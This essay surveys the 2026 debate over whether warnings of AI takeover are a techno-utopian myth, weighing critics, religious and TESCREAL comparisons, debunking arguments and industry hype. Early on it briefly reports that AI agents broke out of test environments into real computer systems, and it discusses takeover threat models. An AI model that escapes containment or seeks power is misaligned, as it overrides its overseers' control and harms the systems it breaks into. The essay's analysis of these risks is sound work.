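# Are claims that machines will soon rule the world a techno-utopian myth? The arguments on each side

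## What is claimed, and what the charge of myth means

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds systems to do tasks that take intelligence when people do them, and the term also refers to those systems. Some of the people who build them, and some other scientists and campaigners, think that machines more intelligent than people may soon take control of human affairs, and that humanity might not survive. Critics call this a techno-utopian myth, a story that grows out of overestimates of the technology, hopes of escaping human limits, and commercial interest. Versions of the dispute go back more than a century, and it reached the general public in September 2026.

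On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. He had spent three years there and at its rival OpenAI working on pretraining, which fits a model to vast amounts of text. According to Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", and that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

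Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), publicly agreed with Coxon. In a post that appears in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent and said Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Some later accounts misattributed the figure to Coxon.

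Both were talking about future systems. Hubinger called the risk from present models low. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reported that Coxon told CNN there was no risk of extinction "right now", because current models could at worst hack into things and damage infrastructure. During the summer, both companies had already disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face.

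Critics replied quickly. Cal Newport wrote in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to build superintelligent machines, or even whether they are possible. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour called the warnings "criti-hype", Lee Vinsel's word for criticism that feeds on the hype it attacks. Philip Ball, in Prospect, accused the industry of cultivating a myth of men so clever that their inventions must be dangerous. The Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) cited Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND, who regards forecasts of extinction as prophecies that rest on untestable assumptions. These writers reach the same verdict for different reasons, and telling those reasons apart requires defining some terms.

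### The terms

Most of the argument concerns large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI that ChatGPT and Claude run on. An LLM is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, which a company trains on very large amounts of text until it predicts well what comes next. An agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps, using software that runs an LLM in a loop and gives it tools such as a browser or a code editor. Agents carried out the summer's break-ins.

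Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do about as well as people across the whole range of intellectual tasks, but there is no agreed standard for judging this. Ball writes in Prospect that the usual benchmark is the average human on any cognitive task, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has spoken of replacing a "median" human. He adds that empathy tends to be dropped from the list of tasks once somebody asks about it. In *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, Rehak (2025) describes a far more demanding conception, in which AGI would also need consciousness and emotions. People who disagree about whether AGI is near may therefore be using different definitions.

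A superintelligence would far exceed the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. It would supposedly arise through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems, each round faster than the last. The singularity is the point at which machine intelligence passes ours and improves itself so fast that people can no longer predict or control events. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave roughly this definition in 1993. In the summer of 2026, Altman told a podcast that we are now "in the singularity", and a commentator in DT Next judged that claim by Vinge's definition. By that definition we were not in the singularity, since people could still switch the machines off and decide what to train next.

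Critics also use the terms transhumanism and techno-utopianism. Transhumanism is the view that people can and should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, death and limited intelligence. Techno-utopianism is the belief that technical progress will by itself bring about an ideal or radically transformed world. The two views often appear together. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) describes a single dream in which technology repairs a broken world, lengthens the life of the body and finally frees the mind from it.

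### Five claims in one

"Machines will soon rule the world" (the takeover claim, for short) bundles five separate claims:

1. Machines can equal or exceed human intelligence.
2. This will happen soon.
3. The machines will then improve themselves rapidly.
4. They will seek power.
5. They will get it.

Well-known sceptics reject different items on this list. In their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue on mathematical grounds that a computer could never match human intelligence. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks human-level machines are much further away than enthusiasts suppose, but he doesn't argue that they are impossible in principle. The philosopher David Thorstad argues against the idea of runaway self-improvement. The psychologist Steven Pinker asks why an intelligent machine would want to dominate anybody, since being intelligent doesn't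 entail wanting power. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people can keep power even when machines become very capable.

Refuting one sceptic does not refute the rest. If a company built an undisputed AGI next year, Landgrebe and Smith would be wrong, and so would Brooks, but Pinker's question would be unaffected. The sceptics' arguments also don't form a single case, because some say human-level machines are impossible while others say they are merely a long way off.

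The essayists divide in much the same way. Two of the pieces in the table, the one in DT Next and another in Persuasion, appeared before Coxon resigned. The Persuasion writer has been around computers since nearly the start of the industry.

| Critic | What the critic denies | Main ground |
|---|---|---|
| Newport | That superintelligence is near; that models will build it for us | Many key innovations are missing, and larger LLMs will not supply them |
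| Persuasion | That one can rank machine against human intelligence; runaway improvement; machines with their own goals | Intelligence is a judgement, like beauty; real processes level off |
| DT Next | Self-improvement and independent goals in today's systems | A model's numbers stay fixed after training; people start every new round |
| Seymour in Jacobin | That the machines will seek power | An LLM has no more goals of its own than a thermostat has |
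| Los Angeles Times | That machines could finish us off by themselves | Every route to extinction needs human action and meets heavy constraints |

Some of these grounds are weaker than they look. A running model does not rewrite itself, but Hubinger's worry still applies if AI systems do a growing share of the research that goes into the next model. Vermeer's evidence supports a more cautious conclusion than the headline above it. He and his RAND colleagues studied extinction by nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate climate change, and found that an actor would have to overcome "significant constraints" in each case. They also wrote that such threats "cannot be ruled out".

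Most risk proponents, meaning those who think an AI takeover is likely enough to need serious precautions now, assign a takeover some probability rather than claiming it will happen. Both sides tend to skip this distinction. Somebody who puts the chance of extinction at a little over 10 percent thinks survival is much more likely. Showing that a takeover is improbable therefore doesn't answer that person unless the probability is shown to be well below 10 percent.

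People who differ moderately on each of the five claims can differ widely on how likely all five are to be true. Suppose one person gives each claim a probability of 63 percent, assuming the ones before it hold. The probability that all five are true is then about 10 percent. For someone who gives each claim 40 percent, it is about 1 percent. The first person will probably want emergency measures, while the second may not.

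The multiplication is rough and can mislead. Not every step is strictly necessary, since machines that improved slowly could still overtake us eventually, and people might hand over control to machines that never sought it. Rule and extinction are also different outcomes. Machines could rule without wiping us out, and a reckless government armed with AI could do enormous harm without any machine being in charge.

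### Three meanings of "myth"

In everyday speech, a myth is a false belief that many people hold. Newport's "fairy tale" is a charge of this kind. To justify it, a critic has to show that at least one of the five claims is false or that nobody has good reason to believe it, and history and psychology alone can't show either.

Media scholars use "myth" differently. Mosco (2002), in *From Here to Banality*, treats myths as living stories that help people cope with the contradictions of life, and he collected those that greeted earlier inventions. In 1858 the British ambassador toasted the transatlantic telegraph as a promoter of "peace and harmony throughout the world". Marconi expected radio to bring permanent world peace. David Sarnoff of the broadcaster RCA promised that television would bring better understanding among all peoples, and cable television was supposed to cure urban riots.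 Mosco argues that each generation forgot what the previous one had said about its own machines. In his later book *The Digital Sublime*, he wrote that myths are not true or false "but living or dead". IFTF's *The Digital Sublime* traces this formula to the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre.

Natale and Ballatore (2020), in *Imagining the thinking machine*, applied this idea to AI. They searched *Scientific American* and *New Scientist* from the 1950s to the mid-1970s, closely read about 100 articles from each, and found three habits that kept the notion of a thinking machine alive. Writers described computers in words borrowed from brains and living things. They predicted that computers would soon do whatever they could not yet do. They also argued with each other, which drew attention to the subject, so sceptics helped sustain the story they disputed. Leading researchers wrote this way themselves,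 rather than being misrepresented by journalists.

A myth in this sense may be true. *Imagining the thinking machine* says explicitly that historians should explain true and false beliefs about technology by the same kinds of cause. What matters is what people do because of the story. Newport, who thinks the story is false, gives an example. In his view, OpenAI ran the reckless experiments that led to the Hugging Face break-in because its staff believed they were on the way to superintelligence. The break-in did damage whether or not superintelligence is possible.

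"Myth" can also mean a story that serves somebody's interest. Roland Barthes, the French critic, called myth "depoliticized speech", and Wegenstein, reviewing *The Digital Sublime*, places Mosco in that tradition, in which a myth hides the conflicts in a community and so makes a political arrangement look like a fact of nature. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, finds this kind of myth in the idea that superintelligence is inevitable and that only its builders can keep us safe from it. Mark O'Connell argues in The Irish Times that talk of extinction helps the industry raise capital, because it implies that a product that could wipe out humanity in the wrong hands must be worth a great deal in the right ones.

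Such a charge can be fair even when everybody involved is sincere, and Seymour does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say. In Coxon's case, a financial motive is hard to find. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he told Axios he had left after four months, before any of his shares vested. Even if the motive were clear, it would only support what philosophers call a debunking argument, which holds that a belief is unreliable because of where it comes from but offers no evidence against its content. Such an argument gives us a reason to stop taking the companies' word for it, but not to believe the opposite. If a tobacco company had profited from warning that cigarettes were harmful, the warning would still have been true.

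Many of the September essays shift between these meanings, often within a paragraph. Showing that the story of AI takeover is old, stirring and good for business does not settle whether machines will seek power.

### Why prophets of doom count as utopians

The critics call even people who expect the end of the world utopians. In the critics' view, optimists and pessimists agree on nearly everything. Both believe that AI will soon be powerful enough to remake the world, and they differ about whether we will like the result. Seymour calls malevolent superintelligence the "dark obverse" of the singularity. West Coast Stat Views' *AI doomsters and Dial F for Frankenstein* (2026) describes techno-optimism as a belief that the coming change will be fast and large, whether wonderful or catastrophic, and so treats the techno-optimists' quarrel with the doomsters as a dispute between sects.

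The biographies of leading figures lend this some support. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book made superintelligence a serious topic, has long had ties to the transhumanist movement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, now the best-known person predicting human extinction from AI, devoted himself as a teenager to bringing superintelligence about. Konstantinou writes in *Move Fast and Kill All Humans* that he hoped it would fill the stars "with fun and wonder". Even his later ambitions for humanity include perfect health and immortality, according to Farrell (2026) in *What AI debates have to do with alchemy*. In *The sirens of the AI apocalypse*, Mudd (2026) says the people driving AI forward can themselves see catastrophe as a passage to something greater, including superintelligence, the settlement of space and perhaps immortality.

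This is a convincing account of where the ideas come from, but as an objection it proves less than its proponents seem to think. In 1945 the generals who wanted the atomic bomb and the physicists who feared it also agreed about its power, and the bomb worked. Agreement between enthusiasts and alarmists is a sign of error only if the premise they share is wrong, which returns us to the five claims. The label also fits some people badly. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI and left Google in 2023 to speak about its dangers, called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable" on British television. His concern grew out of work on neural networks, and people can share it without dreaming of immortality. People who demand a halt do not believe that technical progress will bring about an ideal world by itself. They are techno-utopians only in the wide sense, in which "radically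 transformed" can include human extinction.

### From Butler to Yudkowsky and Soares

Ball is right that the threat from artificial beings is an old tale. But the five claims did not all appear at the same time, and the reasons given for them changed a good deal over time.

In 1863 Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, published a letter called "Darwin among the Machines" in a Christchurch newspaper. He argued that machines were evolving much faster than animals and would in time hold supremacy over the world, when people would be to them what horses and dogs are to us. He proposed war to the death against every machine, though it is unclear how seriously he meant it. He reworked the idea in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*. Butler set no date, and he expected machines to prevail because people kept improving them, not because the machines planned it. Few readers can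 have worried much about this. The closest thing to a technological apocalypse that Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) describes in that period is the fear that coal would run out, and even that worried intellectuals far more than the public.

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) gave the machines a motive for revolt. In it, Rossum's Universal Robots manufactures artificial workers from something like flesh, not metal. Čapek's word for them, still used today, comes from the Czech *robota*, forced labour. The company's director promises that they will soon produce so much that goods will cost practically nothing and people will be free to perfect themselves. Instead people stop having children, governments arm the robots, and the robots rise and kill everyone except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. The promise of utopia and the extermination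 of humanity were thus already part of the same story in 1920, and both came from the same factory. But Čapek needed a special cause for the revolt, so he had one of the company's scientists alter some of the robots to make them more like people.

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, took the idea beyond fiction in a 1951 talk. He argued that machines able to learn from experience would soon surpass us and that "we should have to expect the machines to take control", citing *Erewhon*. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that machines could rapidly improve themselves, causing an intelligence explosion. Vinge developed this into the singularity in 1993 and predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years.

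Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) returned to the question of motive and left out resentment. His best-known illustration is an AI that hates nobody but, because its only task is to make as many paper clips as possible, ends up turning everything, including people, into paper clips or the means of making them. Seymour's reply about thermostats targets this version of the argument, as does much of the later literature on whether machines would seek power. In 2025, a year before Coxon resigned, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took the argument to its extreme in a book whose title is its conclusion, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

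## Superintelligence as a secular religion

Yudkowsky and Soares argue from the way companies train AI, but many critics see a much older pattern of religious belief in their conclusion. They charge that believers in superintelligence have kept the pattern and replaced God with a machine. In the wider story about superintelligence, a coming rupture will end the world we know and bring a being of almost unlimited power, and people will either live for ever or perish. A small group understands this and has to warn everybody else. Scholars of religion call such beliefs apocalyptic, and millenarian if a perfect age follows the catastrophe.

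Thelot breaks the pattern into six steps: a fallen world, a prophecy, a time of tribulation, a moment when humanity's survival is at stake, intervention by a higher power, and utopia. In the AI version, our imperfect bodies and minds are the fallen state, mass unemployment is part of the tribulation, and the researcher who works out how to align a superintelligence is the saviour. A few people have meant the religious language literally. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) mentions Way of the Future, a 2015 attempt to found a religion that would worship a godhead based on AI.

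The phrase "secular religion" comes partly from the political philosopher Eric Voegelin, who criticised modern thinkers for promising in this world a salvation that belonged to the next. Bentz (2025), in *Homo Deus as Utopian Myth*, makes the same criticism of the historian Yuval Noah Harari's forecasts of godlike, upgraded humans.

### Who makes the comparison, and from what

The historian David Noble makes the longest historical case in *The Religion of Technology* (1997). He begins at the ninth-century court of Charles the Bald, where the philosopher John Scotus Erigena taught that the mechanical arts could restore some of the likeness to God that Adam lost in the fall. Noble follows this idea through medieval brotherhoods, Francis Bacon and Isaac Newton to modern work on atomic weapons, space flight, AI and genetic engineering. His evidence is mostly what scientists and engineers wrote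 and did. In his review of the book, Felix Stalder picks out Buzz Aldrin, who asked Mission Control for radio silence after landing on the Moon and took communion. Among AI pioneers, Noble found a fixation on bodiless intelligence as a step towards personal immortality.

People who cite Noble often go further than he did. In a passage quoted in The Frailest Thing's *Algorithms Who Art in Apps, Hallowed Be Thy Code*, he explains that he means technology and religion grew up together and religious belief still runs through technological work, not that technology has become a new religion with its own clergy and articles of faith. Even this may be too strong. Michael Barnes, a professor of religious studies, points out in Metanexus' *Review of David F. Nobles’ “The Religion of Technology”* that the horse collar and the spread of windmills came before the theology said to have inspired them.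 Inventors in a Christian culture had to present their work as godly or risk a charge of magic, so the religious language may have been a justification after the fact. Barnes also complains that Noble never shows what proportion of engineers shared the beliefs he quotes. The same complaint applies to much of the later literature, which relies on the most quotable people in the field.

For *Apocalyptic AI*, Robert Geraci (2010) interviewed roboticists, AI researchers and devotees of the online world Second Life. He traced ideas in popular science books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil to Jewish and Christian apocalyptic traditions. Petr Mareš's *Technological Singularity* (2026) lists the motifs that Geraci found in both the books and the traditions: a cosmos split between two opposed sides, a sense of alienation, the promise of a new world and the desire for immortality.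 Moravec and Kurzweil expect us to become immortal by copying our minds into machines.

Mareš works from published texts. He reads the singularity as a myth in four parts: a prophecy, an identity crisis as humans lose their special position, a threshold phase in which humanity is neither one thing nor the other, and salvation. In his view, the "AI paradise" and the "cyber-apocalypse" reinforce each other. He also writes that the important question is how the story shapes people's expectations, not whether the singularity will happen, and he calls the thirty-year forecast Vinge made in 1993 remarkably prescient. He uses "myth" in the media scholars' sense, so a reader could accept nearly all of his analysis and still expect superintelligence.

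Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who helped create virtual reality, argues in essays such as "The First Church of Robotics" (2010) and "The Myth of AI" (2014) that engineers have rebuilt traditional religious ideas in technical form. One of his examples is machine translation, which relies on an enormous number of translations by people who are overlooked when the machine gets the credit. Lanier compares this to religions in which people believed they were serving a god's needs but were in fact supporting its priests. His complaint is about who gets the credit and the pay, so it would still apply even if machines surpassed us.

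Adam Becker, an astrophysicist turned science writer, extends the comparison to the people who now run AI companies. His book *More Everything Forever* (2025) describes what he calls an "ideology of technological salvation", in which humanity need only align the AI and technology will take care of the rest. Farrell's review of the book, *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (2025), explains how a loose community around San Francisco assembled this ideology from analytic philosophy and science fiction long before chatbots like ChatGPT existed. Members of this community helped to found OpenAI. The ideology even has a version of damnation in a notorious thought experiment called Roko's Basilisk, where a future AI torments for ever anyone who knew that it might exist and did not do everything possible to bring it about.

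Becker thinks the believers are not stupid but badly wrong, because they wish away physical limits and the political problems that come with them. Farrell draws on the sociologist Max Weber, who argued that Calvinists' fear of damnation drove the work and saving that helped build the modern economy. Farrell suggests, though he isn't sure, that a similar faith led people to fund AI models that would otherwise have looked too speculative and too expensive. If he is right, an irrational belief can still help produce the thing believed in.

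### The TESCREAL thesis

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres link the pattern to particular movements and trace it to darker origins. In a 2024 paper, they argue that seven overlapping movements, whose initials spell TESCREAL, drive the race to build AGI. The table draws on Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, in which Torres, who coined the acronym, describes each movement.

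| Movement | Central idea | Link to the rest, according to Torres |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Use technology to make people into something better than human | The backbone of the bundle |
| Extropianism | Perpetual progress and self-transformation | The organised transhumanist movement of the late 1980s and early 1990s; Bostrom and Yudkowsky both took part |
| Singularitarianism | The singularity will bring about the transformed future | A variant of transhumanism |
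| Cosmism | Merge with machines and spread through the universe | Its manifesto is by Ben Goertzel, a former Extropian who popularised the term AGI |
| Rationalism | Train people to reason better | Grew out of LessWrong, a website Yudkowsky founded in 2009 |
| Effective altruism | Use evidence and calculation to do the most good | Applies the Rationalists' methods to ethics |
| Longtermism | Effects on the far future matter most | Came out of effective altruism and pioneered AI safety research |

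Gebru and Torres's paper draws on three kinds of material, according to Jaiswal's (2025) summary, *The TESCREAL Bundle*: the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting on projects and money, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. Eugenics sought to improve the human stock by controlling who has children. Gebru and Torres describe a first wave, which began with Francis Galton's work in the nineteenth century and declined in the 1970s, and a second in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to make it possible to improve people within a single generation. They connect the two through transhumanism. Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.

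They also claim that the old attitudes survive, and much of their evidence concerns the movements' preoccupation with IQ. Torres cites an email to the Extropian mailing list in which Bostrom wrote that Black people were less intelligent than white people. Bostrom has since apologised, though Torres thinks he did not retract the claim about race. Bostrom also published a list of existential risks that included the possibility of less intellectually talented people having more children than others over a long period.

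Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can design proper tests for a system that is supposed to do everything, so companies that pursue AGI release unsafe products. They say the work also uses up energy and data in ways that mainly harm marginalised groups, and that talk of saving humanity helps the companies avoid answering for harm they have already done. Jaiswal reports that they recommend building well-defined systems for particular purposes. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) describes a more sweeping argument among AI ethics researchers, that these ideologies undermine the moral and intellectual legitimacy of alignment research as a whole.

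The point about testing is the strongest of these conclusions, and it doesn't depend on the history. Engineers can test a bridge against its stated load, but they have no comparable standard for a general-purpose agent. That is also a reason to worry about powerful AI.

James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, dispute the thesis from the left and discussed it on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times* (2025). Their essay "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL" accuses the thesis's proponents of drawing connections the way conspiracy theorists do. Hughes and Sennesh share some of the criticisms of Silicon Valley's elite. But they argue that each of the seven philosophies has a progressive wing, which the acronym hides, and that condemning them wholesale makes it harder to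 think about new technology at all.

Ozy Brennan notes in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that Gebru and Torres place both Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen in the bundle. Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks that people who delay AI are responsible for the deaths of those it could have saved. Brennan concedes that the two share assumptions most people would find strange, including that minds descended from ours should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look like one party to a medieval peasant because both take elections and free speech for granted. Brennan thinks a label for shared assumptions is useful to outsiders, but that Torres treats everybody who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding all of them. Effective altruists quite often accept that advanced AI is dangerous without accepting transhumanism.

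Torres's own position shows better than any example in the reply that one can want AI stopped without wanting utopia. Torres used to be a longtermist, now rejects the techno-utopian vision entirely, and according to Brennan supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Yudkowsky, however, does want utopia. When someone asked him how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI, he answered that enough people should survive to reproduce and feed themselves, because there would then still be a chance of reaching the stars. The thesis describes him and some of his colleagues fairly well, but it fails to explain why people in general fear AI.

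### From resemblance to disbelief

Thelot concludes from the parallels that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties". Geraci, in *Engineering Prophecies*, says that the links he found between robotic and religious prophecy call into question how likely the promised machines are. Both are debunking arguments. Written out with nothing left implicit, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

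1. Belief in a coming superintelligence closely resembles religious belief in the end of the world.
2. It resembles it because both grow from the same roots, such as the fear of death, and not from evidence about machines.
3. Beliefs with those roots appear whether or not they are true.
4. Nobody has independent evidence for this one.
5. Therefore we have no good reason to believe that superintelligence is coming.

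If the four premises are true, the conclusion follows, though like any debunking argument it does not show the belief to be false.

The resemblance is real, but the template is loose enough to fit warnings that nobody regards as religious. Thelot's own secular example is an asteroid that scientists divert at the last second. Asteroids do hit the Earth, astronomers track them, and in 2022 NASA changed the orbit of one by crashing a spacecraft into it. An asteroid warning includes a prophecy, a threat to survival and a few experts who can save us, and governments are right to spend money on the threat. Yudkowsky and Soares's warning fits the template less well than the asteroid warning does, because they expect no rescue from a higher power and call for an international halt.

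Whether the belief grew from religious roots depends on who holds it. Farrell has a good case that Vinge, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky developed their visions well before any matching technology existed. That history explains much less about Turing's 1951 argument, or about Hinton's change of mind after decades of work on neural networks. Barnes's objection to Noble also applies here. People may use religious language to describe something they believe on other grounds, because most of the available words for enormous power are already religious.

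Geraci supports the claim about unreliability by arguing that no apocalyptic vision has yet come true, and he asks why we should believe the latest. Thelot cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for the end of the world, which ought to lower anybody's confidence in someone who predicts another. But if a prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be left to record it, so the list could not include any such successes. Most of the entries also come from religious traditions, and the failure of forecasts based on scripture is weak evidence about forecasts based on experiments. Geraci partly concedes this, saying that Kurzweil and Moravec at least point to measurable progress, which is more promising than a vision in the night. He then objects that their curves leave out surprises and economics, and that exponential growth cannot go on for ever. Those are good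 objections, but they don't depend on whether belief in superintelligence resembles a religion.

The whole argument rests on the remaining claim, that nobody has independent evidence. Studying Revelation or the Extropian mailing list cannot establish this. It requires examining the reasons people give for each of the five claims, and the comparison with religion then becomes a reason to examine them carefully.

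### The genetic fallacy, and when origins count

Rejecting a claim because of its origin, without examining the grounds for it, is the genetic fallacy. Newton, one of Noble's own examples, thought he was a messiah and prophet, according to Stalder's review, and hoped to know the mind of the universe's maker by uncovering its logic. His law of gravitation survived because other people could check it against the planets. The same fallacy could be used to dismiss the critics. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces their rhetoric about millenarianism back to Christian theological disputes of the early and middle twentieth century.

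A claim's origins matter when we have to take somebody's word for it. We can't check a witness's memory, so we ask where the witness was standing. Much of the public debate about AI relies on this kind of testimony. When a researcher puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent, there is no calculation that an outsider could repeat, so it is reasonable to ask what else shaped the estimate, including hopes of immortality or a salary.

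Alarm among a hundred researchers is much less impressive if most of them had read the same books and met at the same gatherings than if each had reached it separately. Farrell calls the community that has shaped the debate monocultural, and he cites research by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, who found that effective altruists built up the field of AI safety around their own preoccupations. The religion comparison is perhaps most useful because it gives us a reason to discount agreement among insiders and to give more weight to people who came to the same worry by another route.

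Such a discount should only remove the weight you gave to other people's conviction. Suppose that, from what you can check yourself, you would give superintelligence within ten years a 5 percent chance, and that the conviction of people in the field has moved you to 20 percent. If you then learn that they would have been just as convinced whether or not it was near, that justifies going back to 5 percent, but no lower.

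A similar sum shows what the resemblance is worth by itself. Suppose you start at 20 percent, which is odds of 1 to 4. If superintelligence were near, people would very probably tell stories of doom and salvation about it; call that 90 percent. If it were far off they would probably do so anyway; call that 95 percent. To update, multiply the odds by the ratio of the two figures:

(1/4) × (0.90/0.95) ≈ 0.237

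These odds correspond to a probability of about 19 percent, so the resemblance lowers the estimate by one percentage point. It would lower the estimate substantially only if such stories were much rarer about technologies that arrive than about those that don't. If they were half as common, the estimate would fall from 20 percent to 11. Nobody seems to have counted how often such stories are told about each group. Noble's four modern cases don't help the debunking argument, since people described atomic weapons and space flight in religious language and both technologies worked.

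### Wells, Szilard and electricity too cheap to meter

Atomic energy is a hard case because the prophecy came decades before the physics. In 1914 H. G. Wells published *The World Set Free*, a novel in which a scientist learns in 1933 how to release the energy inside atoms. Cheap power throws the economy into chaos, and in the 1950s a world war breaks out in which aircraft drop "atomic bombs" on major cities. The survivors set up a world government and begin an age of plenty. The novel follows nearly all of Thelot's steps, and Wells, who spent much of his life campaigning for a world state, badly wanted the ending to come true.

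The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read the book in 1932. In September 1933 he was in London when the newspapers reported that Ernest Rutherford, then the leading nuclear physicist, had dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Szilard was annoyed, and while walking about the city he saw how it might be done. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each of those could set off another atom, and the reaction would spread by itself. He patented the idea and later assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, because he knew from Wells what a chain reaction could lead to. The first atomic bomb exploded in July 1945.

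A critic in 1914 could have made the debunking argument against Wells and seemed to succeed, because the novel was a tale of ruin and redemption by an author with a cause. The critic would have been right to doubt the world government and the details of the bombs, which go on exploding for weeks in the novel, but wrong to doubt that atomic bombs would exist. Wells's idea also had better origins than it appeared to, since he had taken the science from *The Interpretation of Radium* by the chemist Frederick Soddy, who had studied radioactivity in the laboratory.

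Forty years later the same technology inspired a prophecy that failed. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission, told a meeting of science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter", know of great famines only from history books, and live far longer than their parents as scientists learned why people age. Strauss ran the agency in charge of the technology, and working reactors already existed. Nuclear plants now supply roughly a tenth of the world's electricity, but customers still pay for every unit, mainly because the plants cost so much to build.

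A listener could not have told which of the two forecasts to believe from their religious form or from the standing of the people who made them. Strauss's promise depended on construction costs. Wells's bombs were possible only if some element released more neutrons than it absorbed, and Szilard spent years testing the wrong elements before other scientists discovered that uranium splits.

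## Who gains from talk of all-powerful machines

Strauss ran the agency whose technology he was promoting, so his reason for exaggerating its benefits is clear. Many critics accuse the AI industry of a stranger tactic, advertising its products by exaggerating their dangers.

They usually call this criti-hype, a term that Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced in 2021 for critics who accept a product's inflated claims and turn the promise into a threat. Suppose a company claims that its software can read emotions from people's faces. A critic who warns that governments will use it to steer the feelings of whole populations has accepted the company's claim. A critic who doesn't take the claim for granted would ask whether the software works at all, and what happens to a job applicant it misreads.

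Vinsel's essay "You're Doing It Wrong", which Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* took as its starting point, was about critics. Seymour and others have since applied the word to people inside the companies as well. This changes the accusation from repeating a false claim by mistake, as a journalist might, to spreading one as advertising to raise money.

### How a warning could sell a product

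Critics say that fear of a product raises its value to investors, as O'Connell argued, and then gives its builders political influence. Frightened governments ask for advice from the people who seem to understand the machines, who are mostly the people building them. *Views on AI aren't binary* sums up the message to regulators as "you should be scared out of your mind, and only we can help you". Companies can also call for rules on future superhuman systems while avoiding rules on the lesser ones they already sell.

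In his December 2025 Noema essay, O'Sullivan describes executives who cast themselves as humanity's "reluctant guardians", a role that requires vast capital and very little regulation. He writes that if a company is building the last invention humanity will ever need, perhaps the normal measures of a business no longer apply to it, and he thinks this helps explain why Microsoft put $13 billion into OpenAI. According to Internazionale's summary of his article, Seymour argues that the danger also becomes a reason to build faster, because if the careful companies slowed down, less careful ones would overtake them.

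Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, explains why the effect might last. Ordinary hype fades when the product disappoints. "Deep hype" promises a future too distant and vague for anyone to check now, so it can keep attracting money for years. Investors who say they are protecting humanity's future can also present an extreme gamble as an ethical duty. The paper is theoretical and describes how fear and investment could reinforce each other, but it does not measure how much investment fear caused.

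Safe Superintelligence comes close to a direct example of a company that gains from talk of dangerous machines. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, which argues that AI companies make their supposed power to transform society central to their pitch to investors, cites a March 2025 Wall Street Journal report on Ilya Sutskever. He had left OpenAI the year before, and his new company was already worth $30 billion. Its name implies that superintelligence could be dangerous. But investors were also drawn by Sutskever's record as a scientist, and they may have cared more about superintelligence than about safety.

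Promises of wealth and cures are a more familiar way to sell AI than warnings of extinction. *The Myth of AGI* (2025), by the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender, two of the best-known critics of AI hype, opens by citing a promise that AGI is coming "very, very soon" and that superintelligence will then solve problems nobody had thought solvable. Beside it is a photograph of Altman at a news conference with President Trump, announcing an investment in AI infrastructure.

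It is unclear whether warnings bring in any money at all. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) note that funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, while talk of extinction was spreading. They think ChatGPT explains both, because it attracted investors and frightened people. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the fear attracted the investors, but it doesn't rule out that fear had some effect on funding.

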